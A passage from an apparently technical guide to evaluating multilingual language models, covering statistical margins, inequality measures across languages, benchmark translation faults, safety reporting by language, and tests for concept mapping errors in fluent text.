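Model A scored 45 percent on 400 questions in Amharic. The 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 400), or 4.9 points, so the interval runs from 40.1 to 49.9 percent. With 100 questions, the margin would be 9.8 points, because halving the margin takes four times as many questions.

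The difference between two scores has a wider margin than either score alone if the two sets of questions are unrelated. Model A scores 2 points higher in English than in Spanish, and with unrelated questions the margin on that difference would be 4.7 points. The developer would have no good evidence that the model is worse in Spanish. But the questions are translations of one another, so the developer can compare the answers question by question. If model A got 14 questions right only in English and 6 right only in Spanish, the margin shrinks to 2.2 points, which is still slightly more than the difference.

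The formula is unreliable near 0 and 100 percent. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 100 requests, the formula wrongly gives a margin of zero. In such cases, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit at 3 divided by the number of questions, so the true rate could be as high as 3 percent. The intervals also reflect only the chance involved in selecting the questions, not errors from bad translations, a biased judge or a model that answers differently each time.

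### Measures of inequality between languages

Researchers use several measures to describe how unevenly a model performs across languages.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap to English | English score − average of the other languages | 19 | 4 |
| Minimum | Lowest score | 45 | 68 |
| Range | Highest score − lowest score | 43 | 8 |
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation / average | 0.22 | 0.04 |
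| Gini coefficient | Sum of the differences between all pairs of languages / (number of languages² × average) | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Sen welfare | Average × (1 − Gini coefficient) | 64.3 | 71.2 |

The gap to English is easy to understand, but a developer can close it by making the model worse in English. It also uses English as the standard, which makes little sense for a model built mainly for Hindi speakers. The minimum is useful to readers who want a guarantee that no listed language falls below a certain level. But it depends on a single score, often the one based on the fewest questions, and a developer can raise it by leaving out the lowest-scoring language.

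The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure how unequal a model's scores are across languages. It is 0 when every language has the same score and rises towards 1 as the scores become more unequal. Uppadhyay and colleagues point out in *DEPART* that a uniformly weak model does as well on this measure as a uniformly strong one. In their tests of knowledge and understanding, Sarvam-30B and Aya Expanse 32B had almost the same Gini coefficient (0.110 and 0.112), although their mean scores were 35 and 56 percent. Small values can also hide large gaps. The model with the lowest Gini coefficient on those tests, 0.064, still had best and worst languages that differed on average by about a third of its mean score.

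The Gini coefficient also changes depending on whether the developer counts right answers or mistakes. Model A's is 0.12 for right answers but 0.31 for mistakes, because the same differences are divided by a smaller average. The coefficient of variation has the same problem. Sen welfare, named after the economist Amartya Sen, lowers the average when scores are unequal, so a uniformly weak model no longer looks good. It separates models A and B by about 7 points, but the size of the penalty is a value judgement built into the formula.

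For most readers, the list of scores, the minimum and the range are more useful than any index. Indices are more useful for comparing dozens of models, as long as every model was given the same tests in the same languages.

### Comparing languages that took different tests

Languages often have different tests, so a language can look well served because its only test is easy. *Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) analysed 11 datasets, only one of which included Haitian Creole. GPT-4 scored 99.6 percent on the English version of that dataset. A plain average across models and datasets ranked Haitian Creole 10th out of 53 languages. When the analysis separated the difficulty of the tests from the effect of the language, Haitian Creole fell to 34th and Malay rose from 23rd to 13th.

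The team used 1,364 scores of 13 model variants, all from MEGA, a collection of multilingual test results published in 2023. They treated each score as a sum:

score = overall level + language effect + task effect + model effect + noise

A task here is one dataset with one scoring method. A statistical program finds the effects that best fit all the scores together, and the team then calculates four quantities from them:

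- Performance potential is the overall level plus the language effect and the task effect. It estimates what a typical model would score in that language on that task.
- Language potential is the same sum with the average task effect. It estimates what a typical model would score in that language on a typical task.
- The performance realisation ratio is a model's actual score divided by the performance potential. A ratio of 1.1 means the model did 10 percent better than a typical one.
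- The coefficient of variation of that ratio is the standard deviation of a model's ratios divided by their average. A higher value means the model exceeds or falls short of the typical score more unevenly.

GPT-4 had an average ratio of 1.07 and a coefficient of variation of 0.23. The much smaller mBERT, trained separately for each task, had 1.04 and 0.19, so the stronger model was slightly less even across languages. GPT-4's coefficient fell to 0.10 when the test questions were translated into English first. These models are long out of date, but the method can be used on newer ones.

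"Potential" is a misleading name, because it describes what existing models achieve, not what would be possible with more effort. If every model is bad at Wolof, Wolof has a low potential, and a model that is equally bad at it gets a ratio of 1. With only models A and B and one test, the potential of each language is the average of the two scores, which is 82 for English and 56.5 for Amharic. Model A's ratios range from 1.07 in English to 0.80 in Amharic, and model B's from 0.93 to 1.20. Both models have a coefficient of variation of 0.10, although model B's scores are nearly level across languages and model A's are not. Model B's ratios are uneven because its Amharic score is well above the average for that language.

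Two models are far too few to define what is typical, but the same thing can happen with any number of models. The coefficient measures whether a model departs from the usual pattern of strengths and weaknesses. Hu and colleagues chose this deliberately, because they define a fair model as one that performs as well in each language as current resources allow. Checking whether a model scores equally in every language requires a different measure, such as the range.

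The sum also assumes that a language lowers every model's score by the same number of points on every task. This is false for models A and B, since one scores 43 points lower in Amharic than in English and the other only 8 points lower. Some of the published rankings are also hard to believe. Japanese came 49th, just behind Quechua, which has far less digital text. The language rankings did, however, agree fairly well with those from two other test collections (rank correlations of 0.87 and 0.79). The method is therefore useful for correcting an average distorted by easy or hard tests, but its ranking of an individual language needs checking against the actual scores.

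### Separating the causes of gaps

*DEPART* extends this approach by estimating how much of the difference in scores between languages can be predicted from facts about those languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues fitted their statistical model in several stages to the scores of seven open language models, treating tests of understanding and tests of reasoning separately.

They began with the same kind of sum as Hu and colleagues, made up of effects for the benchmark, the language and the model. At this stage, a language typically differed from the average by 7.8 points on understanding and 8.8 on reasoning. They then added facts that anyone can look up without running a model, including each language's resource class, script, family and distance from English in grammar and sounds. The differences that these facts could not account for shrank to 3.5 and 2.1 points. The team measures the improvement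 as:

share explained = 1 − (unexplained difference after)² / (unexplained difference before)²

The result was 79 percent for understanding (range 57 to 93 percent) and 92 percent for reasoning (range 73 to 99 percent). In a check using a different statistical method, predictions for languages left out of the fitting were off by about 4 points on understanding and 7 on reasoning. A language's script or family therefore gives a developer a fair idea of where to expect poor results, but it does not replace testing.

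In the last stage, the team added facts about each pairing of model and language, and allowed for combinations, such as a model that is unusually good at one benchmark. On reasoning, combinations of model and benchmark accounted for 46 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 13 percent for overall differences between models. A model that is good at mathematics in many languages may be mediocre at common sense in the same languages. A single average for "multilingual reasoning" would hide these differences between benchmarks, which are larger than the overall differences between models that the average is meant to show.

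Another 7 to 9 percent of the variation came from the specific combination of model and language. Some models were about 5 points better or worse in a language than all the other information would predict. The team suspects that undisclosed choices of training data are responsible. Results from another developer's model can't reveal such a weakness, so each model needs its own test in every language its developer claims it supports.

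Some models did worse on reasoning in languages whose words the tokenizer splits into many pieces, while others hardly changed. The average effect across the seven models was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, but individual effects typically differed from that average by about 6 points.

All of these results are correlations. Languages that share a script often also share a region, a language family and a shortage of training text, so the analysis can't show which of these a developer should address. Seven is also a small number of models for estimating how models differ.

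### Small cells

A developer may have only a few questions for some languages. Suppose model A was also tested on 40 questions in Tigrinya, a language related to Amharic, and got 24 right. Its score is 60 percent, with a margin of error of 15 points, so the true score could be from 45 to 75 percent.

Partial pooling combines such a score with evidence from similar languages. It moves the estimate towards the group's average, and it moves it further when the language has fewer questions. Suppose model A averages 45 percent in comparable languages, and its true scores there have a standard deviation of 6 points. The weight on Tigrinya's own result is the variance between languages divided by the sum of that variance and the variance due to sampling:

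6² / (6² + 7.7²) = 36 / 96, or about 0.38

The pooled estimate is 0.375 × 60 + 0.625 × 45 = 51 percent. If the same score of 60 came from 400 questions, its weight would be 0.86 and the estimate would be 58 percent. *DEPART* uses a version of this method because many of its combinations of language and benchmark have only one result.

Pooling reduces the average error across many small cells, but it can give wrong estimates for unusual ones. If model A is much worse in Tigrinya than in similar languages, pooling will make it look better in Tigrinya than it is, and the users who most need a warning will not get one. The developer should therefore publish the raw score and the number of questions next to any pooled estimate, and name the languages it pooled.

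A developer that shortens its tests to save money has to check what the short version can still detect. *Beyond Scores and Rankings* (Wei, 2026) compared ways of choosing a small subset of questions from eight multilingual benchmarks. The methods that best preserved the ranking of models were not always the best at finding each model's weak abilities. A subset that correctly ranks model A above model B could still miss that model A fails in Amharic.

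### Many comparisons

When a developer compares many results with English, some gaps are likely to look significant by chance. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 20 independent comparisons with no real differences have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. It is therefore unsafe to pick out the worst-looking of 20 languages and announce a problem, or the best-looking one and announce an improvement.

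The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. It prevents nearly all false alarms but misses many real gaps. Uppadhyay and colleagues instead used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep false alarms to at most 5 percent of the gaps flagged, on average. It ranks the p-values (the probabilities of seeing a gap at least this large by chance) from smallest to largest and gives each a limit equal to its rank × 0.05 / the number of comparisons. It then finds the last p-value that is under its limit and flags that gap and every gap ranked before it.

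Suppose five languages have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.035, 0.045 and 0.30. Four are below 0.05, but the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure compares the five values with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, in that order, and flags only the first two. Bonferroni flags only the first. An unflagged gap may still be real, so if a mistake in that language could hurt someone, the developer should collect more questions and test again.

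Sometimes a test finds far more gaps between languages than chance would produce. In December 2026, the software company ServiceNow published a test of six voice agents in nine languages. According to Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026), an AI-written news summary, 153 of the 384 measured gaps to English were significantly negative. At a 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about ten.

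### Missing cells

Leaving out a language can change an average as much as changing a score does. Without Amharic, model A averages 79.8 percent and model B 74.0, so A leads by almost 6 points instead of tying. A developer who couldn't find Amharic speakers in time might leave the language out in good faith, but the average would still mislead readers. Counting the missing score as zero would also be wrong, because no one has shown that the model fails in that language.

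The table of results should therefore include a row for every language in the claim, whether or not it has a score. For model A, it could look like this:

| Language | Questions | Score | 95% interval | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 400 | 88 | 85–91 | 84 |
| Spanish | 400 | 86 | 83–89 | 81 |
| Hindi | 400 | 79 | 75–83 | 72 |
| Swahili | 400 | 66 | 61–71 | 55 |
| Amharic | 400 | 45 | 40–50 | 27 |
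| Tigrinya | 40 | 60 | 45–75 | 47 |
| Somali | 0 | Not tested | Not known | Not known |

Developers who put an average below a table of results by language should state which rows it includes. When comparing two models, they should use only the languages in which both have scores, and list the languages they leave out.

### Gaps caused by the test

A score gap between two languages may come partly or entirely from the test. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that human translators put into ten languages. GPT-5 scored 97.6 percent in English and 80.0 percent in French. This 17.6-point gap is surprising for a language with so much training text, and other models also did badly in French.

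The researchers found two faults. The program that read the models' answers expected English number formats, so it could misread a French answer such as "2.000", meaning two thousand. Replacing the program raised GPT-5's French score from 80.0 to 90.0. Some questions were also mistranslated or unclear. In the German version, for example, a discount on every second glass had become a discount on every additional glass. After the team corrected the questions as well, the same GPT-5 model scored 98.4 in French and 99.6 in English, leaving a gap of 1.2 points, or three questions.

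Gemma 3 27B's score rose even more in Bengali, from 45.2 to 91.2 percent, mostly because the old program could not read Bengali digits. Some gaps remained after the corrections. GPT OSS 20B, a smaller open model, scored 81.2 percent in Swahili and 99.6 percent in English. Peter and colleagues looked for translation errors mainly where most strong models failed, so they may have missed faults that made a question easier. The strongest models now get nearly everything right on MGSM, so it could not reveal a gap between them on harder problems.

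*Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (Thellmann, Stadler et al., 2026) also found that translation errors were associated with lower scores, even after controlling for whether the model answered the English question correctly and for faults in the English original.

These findings also limit what agreement between models can prove. In *DEPART*, largely the same languages were hardest for all seven models, and the paper reasonably concludes that the gaps were not sampling noise. But the same pattern would appear if the models were all tested on the same bad translation, as happened with French in MGSM, one of *DEPART*'s 15 benchmarks. A fault in a single benchmark should appear in the analysis as an effect specific to that benchmark and language, and such effects accounted for only about 4 percent of the variation. If several benchmarks were poorly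 translated into the same language, however, the analysis would attribute the lower scores to the language itself.

A small gap between languages can also be misleading. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) examined a Qwen3 model's mistakes on competition mathematics in 11 languages and found that most were errors in logic or calculation, not in understanding the question. A model could therefore improve on such a test in every language by getting better at mathematics, without improving its command of any of them.

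Before attributing a gap in one language to the model, the developer can have speakers of that language sort the model's failures into bad questions, wrongly scored answers and real mistakes. If this check doesn't explain model A's 45 percent in Amharic, the developer has a much better reason to look for the cause in the model. Model B's 68 percent on the same questions already makes it unlikely that the test alone caused model A's low score.

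### Reporting safety by language

Safety results need a different summary from ordinary accuracy. Someone who wants harmful help can choose the language in which the model is weakest, so the result for that language describes the risk of deliberate misuse better than a simple or user-weighted average does, even if the language has few ordinary users. A user-weighted average is reasonable for accidental harm, such as bad medical advice to people who asked in good faith, if the results for each language accompany it.

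Government AI safety institutes and other public bodies from eight countries and the European Union have tested safety together in this way. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports their test of two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, in ten languages. These bodies translated more than 6,000 prompts from English, covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). People who knew the languages judged whether each response was acceptable, meaning safe and relevant.

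On average, 85.1 percent of one model's responses were acceptable, and 73.7 percent of the other's. Results in other languages were mostly a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percent. The averages don't show the differences between kinds of harm. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one model responded acceptably to only about half of them. On privacy, though, the models did worse in English than in other languages. English was about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below it for the other.

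A larger comparison, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Koyejo, 2026), also found that English was not always the safest language. It separates a model's general safety from the difficulty of the request, the difficulty of the language and problems specific to a request in one language. Of 61 model configurations, 22 were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. A developer therefore can't assume that English is the safest language and report only how far the others fall below it.

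The joint test also shows why counting unacceptable responses isn't enough. The models gave about as many in Cantonese as in English, but often to different requests, so fixing the English failures would not have fixed the Cantonese ones. Some responses in Telugu were gibberish, which was neither harmful nor useful. The institutes added a "not applicable" label for such cases and later recommended more detailed labels. Some requests were also no longer harmful in another setting. For example, a request to copy T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but the Cantonese reviewers applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired.

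An automated judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9 percent of the Japanese responses and 15.0 percent of the Telugu ones. Most often, the model had given a warning followed by harmful information, and the judge had rated the response as safe because of the warning. Where they disagreed, the published results use the human judgement. Most languages had few reviewers, and each test was run only once. The headline averages may not cover all ten languages, because some had only partly translated prompts.

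The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, recommends reporting results by language, dialect or script, kind of harm, method of asking and disagreement between raters. A row in a safety table could accordingly contain:

- the language, variety and script, and the kind of harm;
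- whether the requests were plain or tried to get around the safety rules;
- the number of harmful requests, and the share that got an unsafe answer, with its interval;
- the share of incoherent answers, counted separately;
- the number of harmless requests, and the share that the model refused;
- how often the raters disagreed with one another and with any automated judge.

Refusals of harmless requests belong in the table because a model that refuses everything in Amharic would otherwise have a perfect safety score. The developer can publish these rates without publishing the harmful requests themselves.

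### Testing the model and the product separately

A chatbot product usually contains a language model, hidden instructions added by the developer, and filters, which are separate programs that block harmful requests or answers. The Frontier Model Forum notes that when safety is worse outside English, the cause may be the model, the filters or both, and recommends testing the model and the deployed product separately to find out which. In another example with invented numbers, a developer sends 400 harmful requests in each of three languages to model A alone, and then to a product built on it.

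| Language | Unsafe answers, model alone | Unsafe answers, product |
|---|---|---|
| English | 16 (4%) | 4 (1%) |
| Hindi | 20 (5%) | 18 (4.5%) |
| Amharic | 72 (18%) | 20 (5%) |

The product is about equally unsafe in Hindi and Amharic, but for different reasons. In Hindi, the model itself is nearly as safe as in English, but the product's extra protections prevent only 2 of 20 unsafe answers, so the developer should improve the Hindi filter. In Amharic, the protections prevent 52 of 72 unsafe answers, and the larger problem is the model.

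If the developer releases model A, companies that build on it may not use the same filters, and their Amharic users could then face a rate closer to 18 percent than to 5. A product's result applies only to the version tested, so a developer who changes a filter has to repeat the product test in every language, even if the model stays the same.

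## Finding wrong concepts in fluent text

Speakers notice bad grammar at once, but they can more easily miss a wrong idea in a well-formed sentence. A concept mapping error occurs when a model wrongly treats a word, practice or institution as equivalent to one in another language or country. The text can do well on fluency (whether it reads naturally) but fail on adequacy (whether it says the right thing).

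*Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) gives an example from French. A model asked to use the word "cravate" (necktie) wrote that someone had used a cravate to pull a horse's saddle. The sentence is grammatical, but a French reader will picture someone pulling a saddle with a necktie. It makes sense only to someone who knows that the English word "tie" can also mean something that fastens.

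### Kinds of wrong concept

The "cravate" sentence uses a real French word in a sense it doesn't have. False friends, which are words that look alike in two languages but mean different things, can cause the same error. In German, for example, *Angel* means "fishing rod". *Thank You, Stingray* (2024) takes its title from "selamat pagi", which means "good morning" in Indonesian and "thank you, stingray" in Tagalog. The study put such words into sentences in both languages and asked models to identify the one sentence that made sense. According to Badanin and colleagues, the models tended to favour the meaning from the language with more data.

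Languages also divide the world into different categories, and kinship is the best-studied case. Northern Sami has separate words for a father's elder brother, a father's younger brother and a mother's brother. English calls them all "uncle" and has no single word for each, which linguists call a lexical gap. In *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022) used Google Translate in December 2021 to translate "My brother is three years younger than me" into five languages. The Russian translation was correct, because Russian has a word for "brother". Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian use separate words for elder and younger brothers, and all four translations used the word for an elder brother. The Korean word also implied that the speaker was male.

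A careful translator could have used the Hungarian word for "sibling", which is vaguer but true. Mongolian has no such word, so the translator would have to work out from the rest of the sentence that the brother is younger.

Language models make mistakes with kinship terms. In *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026), five open models wrote messages that needed particular kinship terms in Hindi, Korean and Tamil. When the prompt spelled out the relationship, GLM-5.1 produced the right term 72 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B only 24 percent. Llama's score was low partly because none of its 162 Korean responses contained any Korean script.

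Some concepts have no equivalent in another language. In *Language Unalignability*, Hsieh and Lian (2026) argue that honorifics, the words and endings that mark respect, cannot be matched one to one across languages even in principle. A test that accepts only one answer for such a concept would itself contain a concept mapping error.

A model can also replace a local object or practice with a foreign or more familiar one. For *ELR-1000*, Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues (2025) collected 1,060 recipes from villagers in eastern India and had models translate some of them into English. One translation turned a curry of star fruit and fish into a dish of bamboo shoot and fish. Another replaced the cook's mortar and pestle with a cutting board and a gas stove. Applying the wrong country's laws and assuming foreign norms are related errors that need their own tests.

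Whether replacing one concept with another counts as an error depends on the purpose of the text. Evaluators in *Be My Cheese?* (2025) praised a Korean translation that turned "Singles Day" into "Pepero Day", a local holiday popular with single people. A similar replacement would be an error in a recipe, because the reader has to buy the ingredients.

### Whether models work through English

One proposed cause of these errors is that models partly work in English even when they read and write another language. A model processes text through a stack of layers that transform lists of numbers, and a final step converts the last list into probabilities for the next token. In a technique called the logit lens, researchers apply that final step to the numbers in a middle layer to see which word they are closest to.

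Schut, Gal and Farquhar (*Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, 2025) used the logit lens on four open models writing in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote the French words for "water" and "lake", the English words appeared first, in its middle layers. This was common for nouns and verbs but rarer for grammatical words such as "the". When the models wrote Mandarin, English equivalents appeared for 41 percent of the words written by Aya 23, which was trained on 23 languages, and 71 percent of those written by Gemma 2, which was trained mainly on English.

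The team then tried to push the models towards a topic, such as animals, by adding numbers to a middle layer. Numbers calculated from English sentences worked better than those calculated from sentences in the language the model was writing in. Schut and colleagues conclude that models choose the main words in a space centred on English and then convert them. If so, a model writing in French about a rope might choose the English concept "tie" and then convert it to the wrong French word.

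Other researchers think the middle layers are shared by all languages rather than specific to English. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on five languages, with English making up 20 to 90 percent of the text. In the 12-layer models, the early and late layers mostly handled one language at a time, while the middle layers responded to the same meanings across several languages. A model trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, showed the same pattern. These models had about 178 million parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with 70 billion in Llama 3.1 70B, one of the four models that Schut and colleagues studied. Harrasse and colleagues accept that a model trained mostly on English may still lean towards it.

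The two explanations make different predictions:

| | Middle layers centred on English | Middle layers shared by all languages |
|---|---|---|
| Source of wrong concepts | Mainly English, even when a closer language is available | Any language with a lot of training text, such as Spanish for a Portuguese answer |
| Effect of reducing the share of English | Fewer errors that follow English | Little change unless the model also gets more text in the language concerned |
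| A model trained without English | Errors that follow whichever language replaced it as the main one | Errors that follow several languages |

These predictions are hard to tell apart in practice because English makes up so much of most training data. A shared representation learned mostly from English text would also produce mostly English-like errors.

The measurements also conflict. In *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026) examined the same internal numbers in three ways. The plain logit lens showed a lot of English. A version of the lens adjusted for each layer, and a comparison with each language's typical patterns, mostly showed the language of the task. Nobody can say which method is right, because there is no independent record of the language a model "works" in. This weakens Schut and colleagues' logit lens evidence, but not their second experiment,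 in which they changed what the models wrote.

Other experiments that intervene inside a model give mixed results. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) found a default to English and other well-resourced languages in Latin script, both by using the logit lens and by copying internal numbers from one run into another. But *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites copying experiments in which researchers could change the language and the concept independently.

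A shared space is not necessarily neutral, either. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared models trained only on English with models trained on English and a second language. It measured where 1,000 English concepts, such as "wedding dress", fell between opposites such as red and white. Adding the second language moved the concepts more than they normally vary between English-only models.

None of these experiments counted wrong concepts in finished answers. A developer therefore can't use them to predict an error rate, and should record the source of each wrong concept instead of assuming it was English.

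### The concept-spilling benchmark

Badanin and colleagues tested the output directly. They took the 100 English words with the most meanings in WordNet, a dictionary database, and had GPT-4o translate each into nine languages. They then asked sixteen models, in the language of each translated word, for exactly five meanings of the word and three examples of each meaning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared the meanings with entries from a dictionary of that language and rejected those it could not match.

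The judge rejected an average of 20 percent of the meanings from the best model, Apertus 70B, and 41 percent of those from the worst, Llama 3.1 8B. To see whether the rejected meanings came from English, the researchers translated those from Llama models into English and checked them against an English dictionary. About 70 percent matched.

One would expect this result if the models had carried over English senses, but the check has no baseline. The team picked English words with unusually many meanings, so even a random wrong guess had a good chance of matching one. Checking the same rejected meanings against a dictionary of a third language would have shown how many matches to expect by chance. The 70 percent figure also applies only to Llama models.

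The rejection rates overstate how often models get meanings wrong in ordinary writing, because the test requires five meanings even when a word has fewer. If a word has only three meanings in the dictionary, a perfect model still has to invent two, and the judge will reject 40 percent of its answers. The researchers intend the test for comparing models, since a better model gives more real meanings before it runs out. They also cite a 2023 study in which very large models usually chose the right sense of an ambiguous English word when they had a whole sentence to translate.

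Gaps in the dictionaries probably raised some rates further. Averaged over the 16 models, the judge rejected about 41 percent of the meanings in Spanish but only 19 to 21 percent in French, Italian and Portuguese. For Claude Sonnet 4, the rates were 44 percent in Spanish and 15 percent in Italian. Spanish is among the languages with the most training text, so incomplete dictionary entries are a more likely explanation than poor Spanish. Badanin and colleagues list dictionary coverage as one of three possible causes. *ChiKhaPo* (2025), a word-translation test for more than 2,700 languages, can also mark a correct synonym wrong if its word list lacks it.

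The judge's verdicts matched those of native speakers on 77 percent of the meanings. The other 23 percent is more than the share it rejected from the best model, so the rejection rates are too uncertain to quote as measurements. The ranking is more reliable, because four different judge models put the 16 models in almost the same order. All the tested models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Evidence from recipes and grammar

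In the recipe study, six models translated whole recipes into English from ten languages, including Bodo, Ho and Santhali. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared the results with human translations and scored them from 1 to 5, separately for adequacy, fluency, comprehensibility and cultural appropriateness. For nearly every model and language, the translations scored higher on fluency and comprehensibility than on adequacy and cultural appropriateness, a result Joshi, Gogoi and colleagues call "fluent falsehood".

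Some translations described a different dish. Silkworm recipes in Bodo became recipes for mushrooms or chicken. Models repeatedly translated "jhingi", which means a gourd in much of eastern India, as prawns, perhaps because the Hindi word for a prawn is "jhinga". In a Ho recipe for drumstick, a long green pod, the cook mentioned learning the dish from a grandfather. One machine translation omitted both the grandfather and the drumstick, and included the instruction "Wait for the elderly to wake up".

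The researchers then gave the models background on the language and its speakers, sample translations, and advice on preserving local terms. Every model improved, and one model's score rose from 1, which means nonsense, to 4 or more. With this help, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly translated the star fruit and the mortar and pestle, but it still added a chopping board, which cooks in these communities almost never use.

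The study is better evidence that such errors happen than of how often they happen. Only three recipes in each language had human translations to compare with, and the paper describes the scores without giving a full table. Models did most of the scoring, and people checked a sample. One judge came from the same company as the top-scoring model. The tested models also wrote in English, their strongest language, so high fluency was to be expected. A model writing in Bodo might make mistakes that readers notice more easily.

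In M-GATE, Burkert and colleagues found that models can translate competently and still miss grammatical errors. They work for RWS, a company that sells translation and other language services and so has a commercial interest in showing that fluent text needs expert checking. The grammar results are weak evidence about concepts, because a Finnish noun with the wrong ending usually still refers to the right thing.

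M-GATE's translation test comes closer to checking for wrong concepts. Of its 100 English sentences, 13 depend on the sense of an ambiguous word. For instance, "scored" has to keep its musical meaning in a sentence about a film composer. Another 12 depend on an exact reference, such as a number or which side of the family a relative belongs to. While looking for harder sentences, the team found that strong models handled numbers, dates and idioms well. The models' most common error was losing track of who did what when a passage had two people of the same gender. These results come from translating each sentence into another language and back, which can hide errors in mapping concepts between languages.

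### Why back-translation misses these errors

Suppose an English speaker has a text translated into a language they don't know, then has it translated back as a check. The table shows what could happen to three sentences.

| English original | What the translation says | Back in English | Visible error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He pulled the saddle with a tie | He pulled the saddle with a necktie (French) | He pulled the saddle with a tie | No |
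| My brother is younger than me | My elder brother is younger than me (Japanese) | My brother is younger than me | No |
| I cooked star fruit with fish | I cooked bamboo shoot with fish (Bodo) | I cooked bamboo shoot with fish | Yes |

Back-translation is reasonably good at finding replaced objects but bad at finding wrong senses and categories. It can reveal the bamboo shoot because English has a different word for it. But "cravate" returns as "tie", which looks right even if the original meant a fastening, because the English word covers both a fastening and a necktie. "Brother" likewise hides a confusion between an elder and a younger brother. Using the same model in both directions makes these errors even harder to find, since a model that turns "tie" into "cravate" is likely to turn "cravate" back into "tie".

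Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that errors in the two directions can cancel out, and that a bad result doesn't show which direction caused it. They cite research in which round-trip scores rose and fell with the quality of one-way translation. That supports using round-trip scores to rank models, but not to certify that a particular text is free of wrong concepts. A better check is to give the translation to a speaker who hasn't seen the original and ask for a literal account in English, which would include "necktie" and "elder brother".

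Other automatic methods are also unreliable for checking concepts. *From Words to Worlds* (2026) compared four common translation scores, including BLEU and chrF, with people's judgements of whether culturally specific phrases were translated correctly, and found weak and unstable correlations. The scores were high for some translations that lost the cultural meaning and low for some that explained it in other words.

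Model judges can also be inconsistent. In *Hard to Translate, Harder to Detect* (2026), a study of meme translation, one judge marked wording from the human-approved translation as a major error. Another judge accepted replacing the Russian commander Kutuzov with Nelson as legitimate, since both were blind in one eye, but scored the versions with Nelson more harshly. When two translations differed only in the name, it marked a major error only in the one with Nelson.

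### A test for wrong concepts

A developer can test for these errors with speakers in five steps:

1. Choose concepts that are likely to go wrong.
2. Have the model use each one in context.
3. Rate fluency and adequacy separately.
4. Classify the errors.
5. Report the error rate among the fluent outputs.

Speakers are the best source of concepts that a model may get wrong. The developer of the Arabic chatbot from the earlier examples might ask Moroccans for family terms, foods, household tools and words that foreigners misuse. The list would include "uncle", because Arabic has different words for a father's brother and a mother's brother. It would also include tanjia, a Marrakesh dish cooked in a clay urn, which a model might confuse with the better-known tagine even without any influence from English.

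Databases can supply more candidates. Khishigsuren and colleagues' database lists 37,370 missing kinship words in 699 languages. For subjects without a database, Jung, Cohen and Bergen (2026), in *Discovering Lexical Gaps Using Embeddings from Multilingual LLMs*, suggest shortlisting candidates using the numbers a model uses to represent words. They measured how far Korean and English emotion adjectives were from their nearest neighbours in the other language. Words without a one-word equivalent were usually farther away, and the method found 18 of 19 such words in Korean and 26 of 27 in English.

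The shortlist would also contain false alarms, so speakers would still have to check it. Given one word with an equivalent and one without, the method ranked them correctly about 80 percent of the time. Jung and colleagues tested only emotion words, in models built for Korean and English, and the method may work less well in a language that the model barely represents. The developer should also include ordinary concepts such as "door" and "water". If the model gets those wrong too, its problem is wider than concept mapping.

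The prompts should require the concept without supplying the word. "Write a message inviting your mother's brother to a wedding", in Moroccan Arabic, is a better test than asking the model to choose from four words for relatives. In *Recognized but Not Produced*, two of the five models did much better when they could choose the kinship term from a list, so a multiple-choice test would have overstated how well they write. Testers can also ask what a local word means, because a model may understand a term it never uses. Several prompts for each concept will show whether an error is occasional or regular.

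One speaker can then rate fluency by reading only the output, while another rates adequacy using the prompt and an agreed description of the concept. Separate raters are useful because a well-written answer may seem more accurate than it is. If one person has to do both, they should rate the fluency of all the outputs before seeing any descriptions. Adequacy raters need local knowledge as well as the language, since an Arabic speaker from Cairo may never have seen a tanjia.

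The raters can sort the results with a short list of categories:

| Category | How to recognise it | What may help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong sense | The word exists but doesn't have this meaning | More text by native writers that uses the word |
| Wrong category | The word is too narrow or too broad, such as "elder brother" for a younger one | Having the model use a broader word or ask the user |
| Replacement | A local thing has become something else | Local sources, or background information in the prompt |
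| Acceptable adaptation | The replacement suits the purpose of the text | Nothing, since this is not an error |
| Other | The content is invented or unrelated | Depends on the cause |

For each error, they should also note whether the wrong concept seems to come from English, another language or a neighbouring dialect, or has no clear source. When a concept has no equivalent, they should accept a correct explanation in several words.

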